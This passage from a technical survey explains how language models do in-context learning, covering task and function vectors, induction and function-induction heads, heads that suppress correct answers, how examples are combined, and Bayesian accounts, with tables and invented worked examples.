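Results varied a good deal between tasks. LLaMA 13B named capital cities correctly 84 per cent of the time with the vector and 86 per cent with demonstrations. Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish correctly 26 per cent of the time with the vector and 76 per cent with demonstrations. LLaMA 30B scored 96 per cent on outputting the first letter in a list without the vector or demonstrations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sensibly counts a task vector as formed only if it brings accuracy close to the level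 with demonstrations and above the level without them. The Spanish vector fails this criterion, and the first-letter task provides almost no evidence either way because accuracy was already so high without a vector.

Hendel and colleagues also gave a model demonstrations of one task while injecting the vector for another. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the *-ing* form, the model output the *-ing* form 95 per cent of the time. In two other pairings, the output matched the injected task 77 and 78 per cent of the time. Some change was likely because the injected vector replaces the information about the demonstrated task held at the arrow token. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but they mostly did not recover the original task from them.

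The vectors also varied little with the particular demonstrations. When the team made 50 vectors for each task from different demonstrations and dummy queries, those for the same task clustered together. Decoding a vector into vocabulary tokens sometimes produced words that described the task. In LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens for the French-to-English translation vector included *English* and *translate*, though neither word was in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the same method produced mostly single letters and common short words.

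These experiments did not show how a model forms the vector or which components add information about the task to the residual stream. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

### A function vector from attention heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts. They then added this average to GPT-J (6 billion parameters) as it processed a word without demonstrations. Adding it at the twelfth layer produced the correct antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. The residual stream holds all the information gathered at a token, much of it irrelevant to the task, so they looked for the attention heads that supply the relevant part.

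For each task, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations and averaged each head's output at the final token. They then corrupted other prompts by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations. The antonym prompt might become *hot -> empty*, *early -> cold*, *full -> late*, *happy ->*. The words and format are the same, but the pairs no longer share a consistent relation, so the model is less likely to output *sad*.

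The test of a head is whether its task average can restore the answer. The team ran the model on a corrupted prompt with a single head's output replaced by that average, and compared the result with an ordinary run on the same prompt. The difference in the probability of the correct answer is the head's causal indirect effect:

effect of head *h* = P(correct, with *h* replaced) − P(correct, with nothing replaced)

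Suppose the corrupted prompt gives *sad* a probability of 0.08, which rises to 0.20 when the researcher patches in a head's average output. The effect is 0.12. If the same patch raises the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.34 on another corrupted antonym prompt, the effect there is 0.04, and the head's mean effect on antonyms is 0.08. Suppose its mean effects on two further tasks, capitals and plurals, are 0.05 and 0.02. The average indirect effect over the three tasks is then 0.05. (These probabilities are invented. Todd and colleagues used 25 corrupted prompts per task and, in GPT-J, 18 tasks.)

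They ranked all the heads by this average and kept the top ten of GPT-J's 448, because adding more brought little further benefit on most tasks. Larger models needed more heads, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for a task *t* is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task:

v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the selected heads *h*

The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. The team added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers.

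The ranking measures each head's effect as a change in the answer's probability, which depends on the starting probability. Heads therefore score highest if they help on prompts where the model was already close to giving the answer. Averaging over tasks also favours heads that contribute to many tasks over heads that matter greatly for one.

### What the function vector can do

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that a model answered correctly when given ten proper demonstrations, so the figures measure how much of that ability the vector recovers. For GPT-J, including the other queries made little difference.

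| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations plus vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations plus vector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Without demonstrations, the function vector worked far better in GPT-J than the averaged residual stream, which reached 9.5 per cent accuracy on the same six tasks. On 34 additional tasks, accuracy with the vector and no demonstrations was 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 per cent in Llama 2 70B. The vector worked better with shuffled demonstrations than with none, probably because even shuffled pairs indicate the format and the kind of word to output.

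The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was *The word "x", means*, with a real word in place of *x*, GPT-J produced the word's antonym within five tokens 1.5 per cent of the time. Adding the antonym vector at the end of the prompt and at each generated token raised this to 55.2 per cent. When the sentence asked for a synonym, adding the vector still raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4 to 52.7 per cent. With the French vector, the model completed *The word "daily" means* with *tous les jours* instead of *every day*. Success varied with the wording and format of the prompt, and using a fixed vector to control a model has other limits.

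Function vectors appear to do more than make certain words more likely. They do seem to favour words that suit the task, since the past-tense vector decoded into tokens such as *received*, *changed* and *killed*. To test whether this explains their effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that matched the originals' top 100 decoded tokens. Without demonstrations in the prompt, the new antonym vector produced 4.8 per cent correct answers, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original. Matching the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens raised this to 39.6 per cent, but the equivalent vector for capital cities reached only 29.0 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original.

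A single function vector produces antonyms in both directions, from *happy* to *sad* and from *sad* to *happy*. This also rules out the simple explanation that the model adds a fixed shift *v* to the query word's vector. Such a shift would have to satisfy both *happy* + *v* = *sad* and *sad* + *v* = *happy*. Adding the equations gives 2*v* = 0, so *v* would have to be zero. Other parts of the network must therefore respond to the function vector differently depending on the word. Consistent with this, adding the vector in the last layers had almost no effect, presumably because too few layers remained to carry out the task.

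Function vectors can sometimes be combined by addition and subtraction. To make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, researchers took the vector for naming the first country's capital, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. This gave 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 32 per cent for ten ordinary demonstrations. The same method gave only 6 per cent accuracy for translating the last word into French, compared with 45 per cent for demonstrations. Only some tasks therefore seem to have separable parts in this representation.

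### Function-vector heads and induction heads

The heads that Todd and colleagues selected attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, as induction heads would, so it was unclear whether the team had found a separate mechanism or another effect of induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

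They gave every head an induction score, which was the share of its attention that followed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, which was the average indirect effect described above. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the others the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. But the scores were related. In most models, the top heads on either score ranked above about 90 to 95 per cent of heads on the other.

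This relationship can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy (here, with ten demonstrations) fell more than when they ablated random heads. But some of those induction heads also had high function-vector scores, so they repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

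The ablation comparison gives function-vector heads some advantage over induction heads, because the function-vector score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention on random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by testing the ablations on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads.

Their results also help explain the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens. Ablating induction heads reduced this improvement more than ablating function-vector heads did in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as the models grew. Induction heads can therefore help a model predict long texts without contributing much to its performance on demonstrated tasks.

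In seven Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads emerged at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a high function-vector score to a high induction score.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that induction is a simpler mechanism from which models develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and the researchers did not test whether removing induction heads during training would stop function-vector heads from forming. Function-vector heads may instead still perform induction alongside other work, which lowers their induction scores. That explanation fits less well with the damage caused by removing function-vector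 heads with low induction scores.

### Copying a function instead of a token

The layout of an induction circuit can also serve for more than copying tokens. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied addition problems in which every answer is one too high:

```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

A model that follows the demonstrations should output 7. All six models the team tested did this at least some of the time, and they improved with more demonstrations. The correct answer never appeared among the demonstrations in this test, so the models could not succeed by copying it.

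Ye and colleagues used path patching on Gemma-2 9B to find the components responsible. Path patching is a form of activation patching in which the altered activation can affect only a chosen destination, such as the output or one head's value vectors. They patched activations from ordinary addition prompts into off-by-one prompts and looked for heads where the patch moved the answer from 7 back to 6.

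In the proposed circuit, early layers compute the ordinary answer, 2, at the equals sign in *1+1=*. At the next token, 3, a previous-token head attends back to the equals sign and registers the difference between the expected answer and the actual one. At the final equals sign, *function induction heads* attend to the answers in the demonstrations and retrieve this difference. They add it to the residual stream, where the model already has 6 as the ordinary answer, and heads in the last two layers help determine the output. Function induction heads therefore transfer the operation of adding one, rather than copying the token 3 or 5 as an ordinary induction head would.

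Six function induction heads were necessary for this behaviour. With sixteen demonstrations, Gemma-2 gave the off-by-one answer 86 per cent of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs with those from ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

The team then added the heads' outputs to a prompt that simply repeats numbers, such as *2=2*, *3=*. One head made the next number up more likely, another favoured all larger digits, and a third suppressed the number itself. None of them produced a clean "add one" alone, but nine heads together did. (Three of the nine had fallen just below the threshold for inclusion in the original six.)

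Gemma-2 uses the same six heads for other shifts. Replacing their outputs substantially lowered accuracy when the demonstrated task was to add two, move each letter two places along the alphabet, or give the option after the correct one in a multiple-choice quiz. Some accuracy remained on the letter and quiz tasks, so other heads must also contribute to those.

Gemma-2 could transfer a constant shift much more reliably than it could learn when to apply one, as tests on addition in base 8 showed. In base 8, 13 + 35 is 50, and the model can reach this answer by adjusting the ordinary sum of 48. The adjustment is needed only when the units add up to eight or more. Gemma-2 failed to make the right adjustment in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed one, and made an unnecessary one in 7 per cent of the others.

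Ye and colleagues found similar circuits in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. In Llama-2 7B, the function induction heads are in the last three of 32 layers, while the ten strongest function-vector heads from Todd and colleagues' study are all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that both kinds of head carry functions, but that the later ones become active only when the model must modify a result it has already computed. They acknowledge that their circuit does not fully reproduce the model's behaviour, and that they tested only functions that involve some kind of shift.

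### Heads that suppress the correct answer

These studies looked mainly for heads that help with the demonstrated task. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that heads that respond to the task can also work against it. The preprint covers three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and a fifth pair to label. One family of rules used comparisons, such as whether the sum exceeds 7, and the other used divisibility.

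Wang used direct logit attribution to shortlist heads whose contribution to the margin depended on the demonstrations' labels, and heads with the largest contributions overall. Wang then compared pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules to determine whether each head supported the correct label or suppressed it. Wang calls the supporting heads *writers*, but they are unrelated to the writer heads in Gao and Gao's circuit. With these roles fixed, Wang ablated each group on 500 new prompts by setting its outputs to zero. The table gives the changes in the margin in nats, and the model's accuracy before and after removing only the suppressing heads.

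| Rules and model | Supporting heads removed | Suppressing heads removed | Both removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without suppressing heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparison, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Comparison, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Comparison, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Divisibility, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
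| Divisibility, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Removing the suppressing heads by setting their outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. When Wang replaced the outputs with their averages instead, the opposing effects on the margin still appeared in all six settings, but the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points.

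The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence than the margins, because these models could barely do the tasks. If the prompts used every rule and every pair of numbers equally often, a model that always answered that the rule did not hold would score about 61 per cent on the comparison rules and 71 per cent on the divisibility rules. A change that only made a model give one label more often could therefore raise its accuracy without making it better at applying the rule.

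The suppression depends on what the demonstrations contain. In Pythia-410M, the head with the strongest direct suppression drew almost all of its negative contribution from the demonstrations' labels. When Wang shuffled this head's value vectors among positions but kept its attention weights fixed, the negative contribution fell by 82 per cent on the comparison rules and 52 per cent on the divisibility rules. The head evidently processed the examples, even though its output favoured the wrong label.

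Its role also changed with the task. The same head slightly supported correct answers on antonyms, where ablating it lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.07, and had almost no effect on capital cities. The whole group of six heads that suppressed correct answers on the comparison rules changed much more. Removing the group lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56, but on capital cities the group still suppressed correct answers. Both the supporting and suppressing groups kept their roles between the two families of number rules in every model. The labels "supporting" and "suppressing" therefore describe what a head does in a particular task.

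### Why a small total effect can mislead

The smallest model's result on the comparison rules shows how an ablation can hide important heads. Removing all fourteen supporting and suppressing heads at once changed the margin by only about 0.002 nats, so they might have seemed to do nothing. Removing the two groups separately moved the margin by a quarter of a nat or more in opposite directions. The near-perfect cancellation partly reflects the method, since replacing all fourteen outputs with their averages instead lowered the margin by 0.17 nats. Even then, the combined effect was smaller than that of either group alone.

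A small effect may also mean that backup heads compensated for the missing ones, which ablating the two groups separately cannot rule out.

Averaging over prompts can also hide changes. In Pythia-410M, removing both groups lowered the average margin on the divisibility rules by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Small improvements in margin evidently corrected many answers, while larger losses on other prompts lowered the average.

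Any ranking that averages over tasks can hide a head's opposing effects. A head that raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.10 on antonyms and lowers it by 0.10 on a labelling task has an average indirect effect of zero. Todd and colleagues' procedure selects the heads with the largest positive averages, so it would leave that head out of the function vector for both tasks. It would also leave out heads that consistently suppress correct answers. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, does not solve this. Wang took the twenty heads with the largest effects in each setting. On the comparison rules, they included 9 of the 14 suppressing heads but only 1 of the 27 supporting heads. On the divisibility rules, they included 16 of the 27 supporting heads but only 1 of the 13 suppressing heads. Wang did not select heads by Todd and colleagues' method, so it is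 still unknown how many of the heads in a function vector oppose the correct answer on some tasks.

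## How several examples are combined

Todd and colleagues built each function vector by averaging over many prompts, so their vectors don't show what each example in a single prompt contributes. Later studies of individual prompts suggest that the model combines examples in two stages. It first adds information from earlier examples to its representation of each example, and attention heads then gather the results at the final position.

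### Linking the examples, then gathering them

The main evidence for these stages comes from *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, in which Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues studied Gemma-2 2B on five tasks. One of the tasks was naming capital cities:

```
France    Paris
Japan     Tokyo
Kenya     Nairobi
Peru
```

In the first stage, contextualisation, the representation of *Nairobi* can include the information that the earlier outputs were also cities. In the second stage, aggregation, information moves from *Paris*, *Tokyo* and *Nairobi* to the separator after *Peru*, where the model outputs *Lima*.

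To measure what contextualisation adds, Bakalova and colleagues cut the connections between examples. They replaced the keys and values that each position receives from other positions with those from a prompt of random words, in every layer and head. They left only three kinds of connection intact: from each input to its own output, from each output to the final position, and from the query to the final position. The model then had to process each example separately before gathering the results.

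With only these connections, the model kept at least 85 per cent of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60 per cent on capital cities and on capitalising words. Restoring some of the links between examples raised every task to at least 90 per cent of normal accuracy when the prompt contained ten examples. The same sets of connections also preserved more than 90 per cent of normal accuracy in the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. Contextualisation happened mostly in the lower half of the layers and aggregation in the middle and upper layers, where function-vector heads did much of the aggregation.

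Further patching showed what information the connections carry. In the capital-cities task, the connections between outputs needed to carry only the type of word. Patching in other cities did little harm, but patching in words that weren't cities lowered accuracy. The connections to the final position usually carried the relation between input and output, since patching them with mismatched pairs such as *France* and *London* made the model fail on four tasks. The exception was matching athletes to sports, where information that the inputs were people and the outputs were sports was nearly enough.

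The final position did not attend more to examples that resembled the query. Patching in attention queries or keys from other valid prompts for the same task had almost no effect on accuracy. This differs from the lookup Gao and Gao found, in which heads attend to labels whose sentences match the query's class. The difference may come from the tasks, since the parcel prompt's answer is stored with particular examples, whereas any country and its capital can show the task.

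*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar order in prompts that pair descriptions with labels. Among the heads that were sensitive to changes in the demonstrations, those up to about layer 38 attended mostly to the demonstrations, and those after about layer 40 attended mostly to the query and the final separator.

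### A function vector as a weighted sum

Bakalova and her colleague Michael Hahn then joined a study of what the second stage computes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate function vector from each prompt. They found that the vector for a prompt with *n* examples is close to a weighted sum of *n* one-example vectors:

v(p) ≈ w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p)

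To extract vᵢ, they kept the whole prompt but let the final position attend only to example *i* and the query. They then summed the function-vector heads' outputs as usual. They fit the weights by least squares over a batch of prompts, so the second example in every prompt in the batch has the same weight, w₂.

Suppose a prompt has two examples, *let -> let* and *make -> made*. The first is ambiguous, because it fits both forming the past tense and copying the input. Let each vector have two entries, the first favouring the past tense and the second favouring copying. (These vectors and weights are invented. The real vectors have 2,304 entries in Gemma-2 2B, and single entries have no such neat meaning.)

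- v₁ = (2, 2) for *let -> let*
- v₂ = (4, 0) for *make -> made*

With weights of 0.5 each, the sum is (1, 1) + (2, 0) = (3, 1), which favours the past tense by three to one. If the full prompt's vector is (3.2, 0.8), its cosine similarity with the sum is 0.997, so the sum is a good approximation. If the weights shift to 0.2 and 0.8 while the examples' own vectors stay the same, the sum becomes (0.4, 0.4) + (3.2, 0) = (3.6, 0.4), which favours the past tense by nine to one.

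In Gemma-2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the actual function vector was at least 0.925. The mean R², the share of the variation in the actual vector that the sum accounts for, was at least 0.875. Both figures held whether the links between examples were intact or cut.

Some of this additivity follows from how attention works, because a head's output can always be split into one part per example. But the attention weights differ between heads and prompts, and they can change when the final position is limited to attending to one example. A single weight for each position still works fairly well across all the selected heads and many prompts, which attention alone does not guarantee.

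Much of the fit comes from a direction that all prompts for a task share. When Wang and colleagues paired each function vector with one-example vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and R² was often 0.70 to 0.80. Using the examples from the function vector's own prompt improved the fit further, while randomly rearranging the entries of the one-example vectors reduced the similarity to nearly zero.

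The researchers also injected the weighted sums into prompts without demonstrations. The sums recovered most of the actual function vectors' accuracy when the links between examples were intact, and a substantial part when the links were cut. This shows that the approximation keeps the part of the vector that makes the model perform the task. However, the researchers compared the mismatched vectors only by their fit, so sums built from the wrong prompts might have worked well too.

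The approximation was less close in a small test of two tasks and two Gemma models with 20 examples. R² ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, and the weighted sums achieved 82 to 112 per cent of the actual vectors' accuracy.

### When some examples are ambiguous

Contextualisation matters more when several examples fit more than one task. Bakalova and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B ten past-tense examples, seven of which used verbs such as *put* that don't change in the past tense. The full model was right 95 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 56 per cent when the links between examples were cut. With the same links cut, accuracy on ordinary past-tense prompts was 93 per cent. Most of the errors on the ambiguous prompts were copies of the query.

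The model's representations of the clear examples evidently need to include information about the ambiguous ones around them. Accuracy fell sharply when the team replaced what the final position received from the clear examples, even when the replacement activations came from a prompt in which every example was clear. Replacing what it received from the ambiguous examples barely changed accuracy, which counts against the explanation that their representations gain information about the correct task from the clear ones.

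Wang and colleagues examined what this information does in six models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Across five tasks, their prompts had about two ambiguous examples for every clear one. In English-to-French translation, for instance, *menu -> menu* is ambiguous and *soldier -> soldat* is clear.

The function-vector heads tended to attend more to clear examples even when the links were cut. This preference came from the examples' keys. When the researchers gave ambiguous examples the keys of clear ones, or the reverse, attention again depended mostly on position.

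The links made the preference much stronger. In ten-example past-tense prompts, the three clear examples received 61 per cent of the attention with the links intact and 32 per cent, close to an even share, with them cut. The fitted weights changed similarly. The table shows them for five-example past-tense prompts in Gemma-2 2B, where the second and fourth examples were clear.

| Links between examples | 1st | 2nd (clear) | 3rd | 4th (clear) | 5th |
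|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cut | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The last example had the largest weight when the links were cut, although it was ambiguous. Keeping the links intact reduced its weight to almost zero and raised the combined weight of the clear examples from 0.52 to 0.89.

On ordinary tasks with ten examples, where every example is clear, the links instead moved some attention from later examples to earlier ones and left it spread almost evenly.

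### Where heads look and what they read

Contextualisation could improve a function vector by changing which positions the heads attend to, through their queries and keys, or what information they take from those positions, through the values. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by running each prompt with the links cut and with them intact, then combining queries and keys from one run with values from the other. Together with the two unmixed runs, this gives four versions of the function vector. They scored each version by the model's accuracy when it was injected into prompts without demonstrations. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

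| | Values with links cut | Values with links intact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Queries and keys with links cut | 40% | 45% |
| Queries and keys with links intact | 70% | 80% |

Contextualising the queries and keys raises accuracy by 30 points with one set of values and 35 with the other, an average of 32.5. Contextualising the values adds 5 or 10 points, an average of 7.5. The two averages add up to the full gain of 40 points.

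The experiments covered 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of examples and placement of the clear ones. Contextualised queries and keys raised accuracy by at least 5 points on average in 146 of them. Contextualised values did so in 56, and the queries and keys also helped in all but 3 of those. The effect of the values was also less predictable, and they sometimes made the vector worse. On ordinary tasks, neither change raised accuracy by as much as 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations.

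The consistent benefit of contextualisation is therefore that heads attend to more useful examples. This fits the finding that clear examples need information about ambiguous ones, because that information can change the clear examples' keys. Bakalova and colleagues patched keys and values together, so their experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

In most of the ambiguous tasks, the examples in the prompt determined which of them the final position attended to most. When Wang and colleagues replaced that position's attention query with one from a prompt whose examples came from an unrelated task, attention moved from clear examples towards ambiguous ones. Changing only the word to be transformed mainly reduced the total attention on the examples. In the capitalisation task, however, that word had more influence than the examples did on which examples the heads attended to most.

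### When examples contradict each other

An ambiguous example is still consistent with the correct task, but some prompts contain examples that contradict each other, either because they demonstrate several tasks or because one of them is wrong.

If the model adds up signals from its examples, a prompt that demonstrates several tasks should produce a mixture of answers to those tasks. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. In each of four tests, every model typically gave appreciable probability to the correct answers for at least two of the tasks. One test's prompt contained 20 examples each of naming a country's capital city, naming its continent and writing its name in uppercase. GPT-3.5 strongly preferred naming the capital city, so the mixture didn't simply match the numbers of examples.

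Xiong and colleagues also reproduced mixed outputs by taking weighted averages of the tasks' vectors. This is consistent with an additive account, but it does not show that the models normally produce mixed outputs this way.

A single wrong example can do more damage than simply adding up the examples' effects would suggest. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to infer an unnamed arithmetic operation from worked examples in one task and learn the meanings of invented words in the other. The researchers changed one example at a time so that its answer followed a different rule.

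A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when the other seven of eight examples were correct, and the size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position. In the arithmetic task, most answers that changed from right to wrong followed the wrong example's rule rather than being arbitrary errors (81 per cent in Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B).

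Probes could detect both rules in the early and middle layers, but the models developed a strong preference for an answer only in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues then looked for heads involved in each stage. Some early and middle heads attended heavily to particular positions and changed their output sharply when the example there was wrong. Some late heads gave less support to the correct rule once the prompt contained a wrong example. Ablating a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10 per cent. When the team ablated the early and middle heads, the late heads also contributed less to the wrong rule.

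If all eight examples had equal weight, the wrong one would supply only an eighth of the sum. The models' errors suggest that the weights are uneven, that later layers amplify a minority signal, or both. Heads may attend to an example because it clearly identifies *a* task, even if it is the wrong one, though neither study tested this. If so, a clear example of multiplication could attract attention in a prompt about addition.

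Demonstrations can also conflict with what a model already knows. *When Context Misleads* (2026) searched the late layers of Qwen3-4B Base for MLP units that became more active when such demonstrations were present and directly favoured the answer the demonstrations implied. The strongest candidates were mostly in layers 33 to 35, although earlier layers may also contribute. Larger Qwen3 models did better on ordinary in-context learning but were more likely to follow misleading demonstrations.

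### Whether more examples strengthen an existing circuit

Adding examples could bring new heads into the computation or make the same heads more effective. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested both possibilities on the circuit of abstraction, induction and retrieval heads that handles rules about arbitrary tokens. The third token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule.

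Gemma-2 2B followed the ABA rule 17 per cent of the time when given one example, and followed the rules 99 per cent of the time when given ten. Mostly the same heads led each stage as the number of examples increased, and some of their causal effects grew up to eightfold. For instance, the leading induction head's effect on ABB prompts rose from 0.9 to 7.4 logits.

Wessel then patched the circuit's activations from ten-example prompts into prompts with fewer examples. This raised ABA accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent with one example, and from 1 to 56 per cent with none. Patching random heads did not help. With no examples, the same two tokens produced an ABA or ABB answer depending on which rule the source prompt had demonstrated.

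Patching may have improved accuracy partly by copying the answer itself, because the source prompts shared the target's query tokens. In the one-example prompts, patching only the retrieval heads raised ABA accuracy to 67 per cent. With no examples, it raised accuracy to only 18 per cent, so copying the answer at the retrieval stage cannot explain the whole effect in those prompts.

A function vector made from the circuit's heads and multiplied by 25 raised ABA accuracy without examples from 1 to 86 per cent. When Wessel also ablated the retrieval heads, accuracy was only 13 per cent, so the vector depends on them to produce the answer. At its original size, the vector raised accuracy only to 2 per cent, so the result is weaker evidence about how the circuit works with ordinary inputs.

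A model's weights are fixed, so they must already allow any circuit that responds to examples. Mostly the same heads carry out the task as the number of examples changes. Llama-3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. In Qwen3-4B, the ranking of the leading heads changed more. Its strongest induction head had its largest effect with two examples and a much smaller one with ten, so more examples do not strengthen every part of the circuit in every model.

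### Copying one example or combining several

One informative example can be enough to identify the tasks in Wang and colleagues' study. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed prompts in which no single example shows how to form the answer. The following prompt has the same structure, with different invented words:

```
small tiv = tiv-ek
big nup = nup-or
one sef = sef-um
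many lod = lod-ash
small one raz = raz-ek-um
small many kib = kib-ek-ash
big one mol = mol-or-um
big many dax =
```

The correct answer is *dax-or-ash*, which combines the endings for *big* and *many*. A model that copies the endings of the closest example will rank *dax-or-um* higher. In most in-context learning tests, both approaches would give the same answer.

Yang and colleagues' preprint covers 17 models and compares only the probabilities of the copied and correct answers. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70 per cent of the two answers' total probability, eight gave it at most 30 per cent, and three were in between. Size did not determine the result. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings.

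The team then blocked attention from the answer position to parts of the prompt. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking attention to the conflicting ending (*um* in this prompt) had about twice as much effect as blocking attention to the requested word *many*. In models that preferred the correct answer, blocking the requested word had several times more effect than blocking the ending.

The copying models still used the query to choose among the combinations shown in the prompt. When the researchers patched in the representation of a different requested word, every model could switch to the corresponding combination if the prompt had already shown it. The Pythia models rarely produced a combination that the prompt had not shown.

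Saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B suggest that these abilities develop separately. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested word became more influential than the closest example. Accuracy on a four-option version of the test first rose above chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could reliably write the missing form only at about 3.6 trillion. Two other training runs met all the criteria for this order, but in most of the sixteen runs examined, the model never learned the task well enough for a full test of the order.

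To suppress copying, the researchers further trained a 360-million-parameter model to stop ten of its attention heads from attending to the closest example's ending, but the model still never wrote the missing form. Models did learn to write missing forms when trained on documents that contained definitions of endings followed by requests to combine them, but they did not reliably improve at other kinds of composition.

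### What additivity leaves unexplained

The weighted sum describes the gathering stage better than the whole process. Each one-example vector is independent of the other examples only when the researchers have cut the links between examples. In the intact model, v₂ can already contain information from the first example. Removing that example would then change v₂ as well as remove w₁v₁, so subtracting w₁v₁ from the sum would not give the new function vector.

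The formula also does not explain what determines its weights. Wang and colleagues estimated an average weight for each position after running the model. They showed that clear examples tend to receive more weight, but they had no measure of ambiguity that could predict an example's weight in a new prompt.

It is also unclear how additivity fits with amplification. If ten examples contributed identical vectors and the weights always summed to one, the weighted sum would be no stronger than any one of them. The growing effects that Wessel reports could come from stronger one-example vectors, from heads attending more to the examples overall, or from changes in later layers. Bayesian accounts instead treat each example as further evidence about the task, so the model would also become more confident as examples accumulate.

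Finally, a function vector affects the output only through the layers that use it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that signals may compete or combine nonlinearly in those layers, and they tested only simple mappings with short answers. In the invented-word prompts, the sum of the lines' contributions might indicate that two endings should be joined, but the model would still have to select *or* and *ash* and put them in the right order.

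## Bayesian inference and gradient descent as explanations of in-context learning

Each circuit described so far explains part of how a model gets from examples to an answer. Two broader theories address the whole process. According to the first, the examples help the model infer which of the tasks it has already learned the prompt calls for. According to the second, the model runs a learning algorithm on the examples while it processes the prompt.

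### Inferring which task the prompt demonstrates

Bayes' rule specifies how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. If the examples are independent once the task is known, the rule takes a simple form in odds:

odds after n examples = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each *rᵢ* is a likelihood ratio, the probability of example *i* if the prompt demonstrates the task divided by its probability if the prompt demonstrates something else. Suppose the odds that a text is a list of antonyms start at 1 to 99, and each pair such as *hot -> cold* is three times as likely in such a list as elsewhere. After four examples, the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45 per cent. The fifth example raises them to 243 to 99, or 71 per cent, which makes the antonym task more likely than not, even though this example is no more informative than the first.

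The model's output would then be an average over tasks, weighted by their probabilities:

P(*sad* | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(*sad* | *happy*, task)

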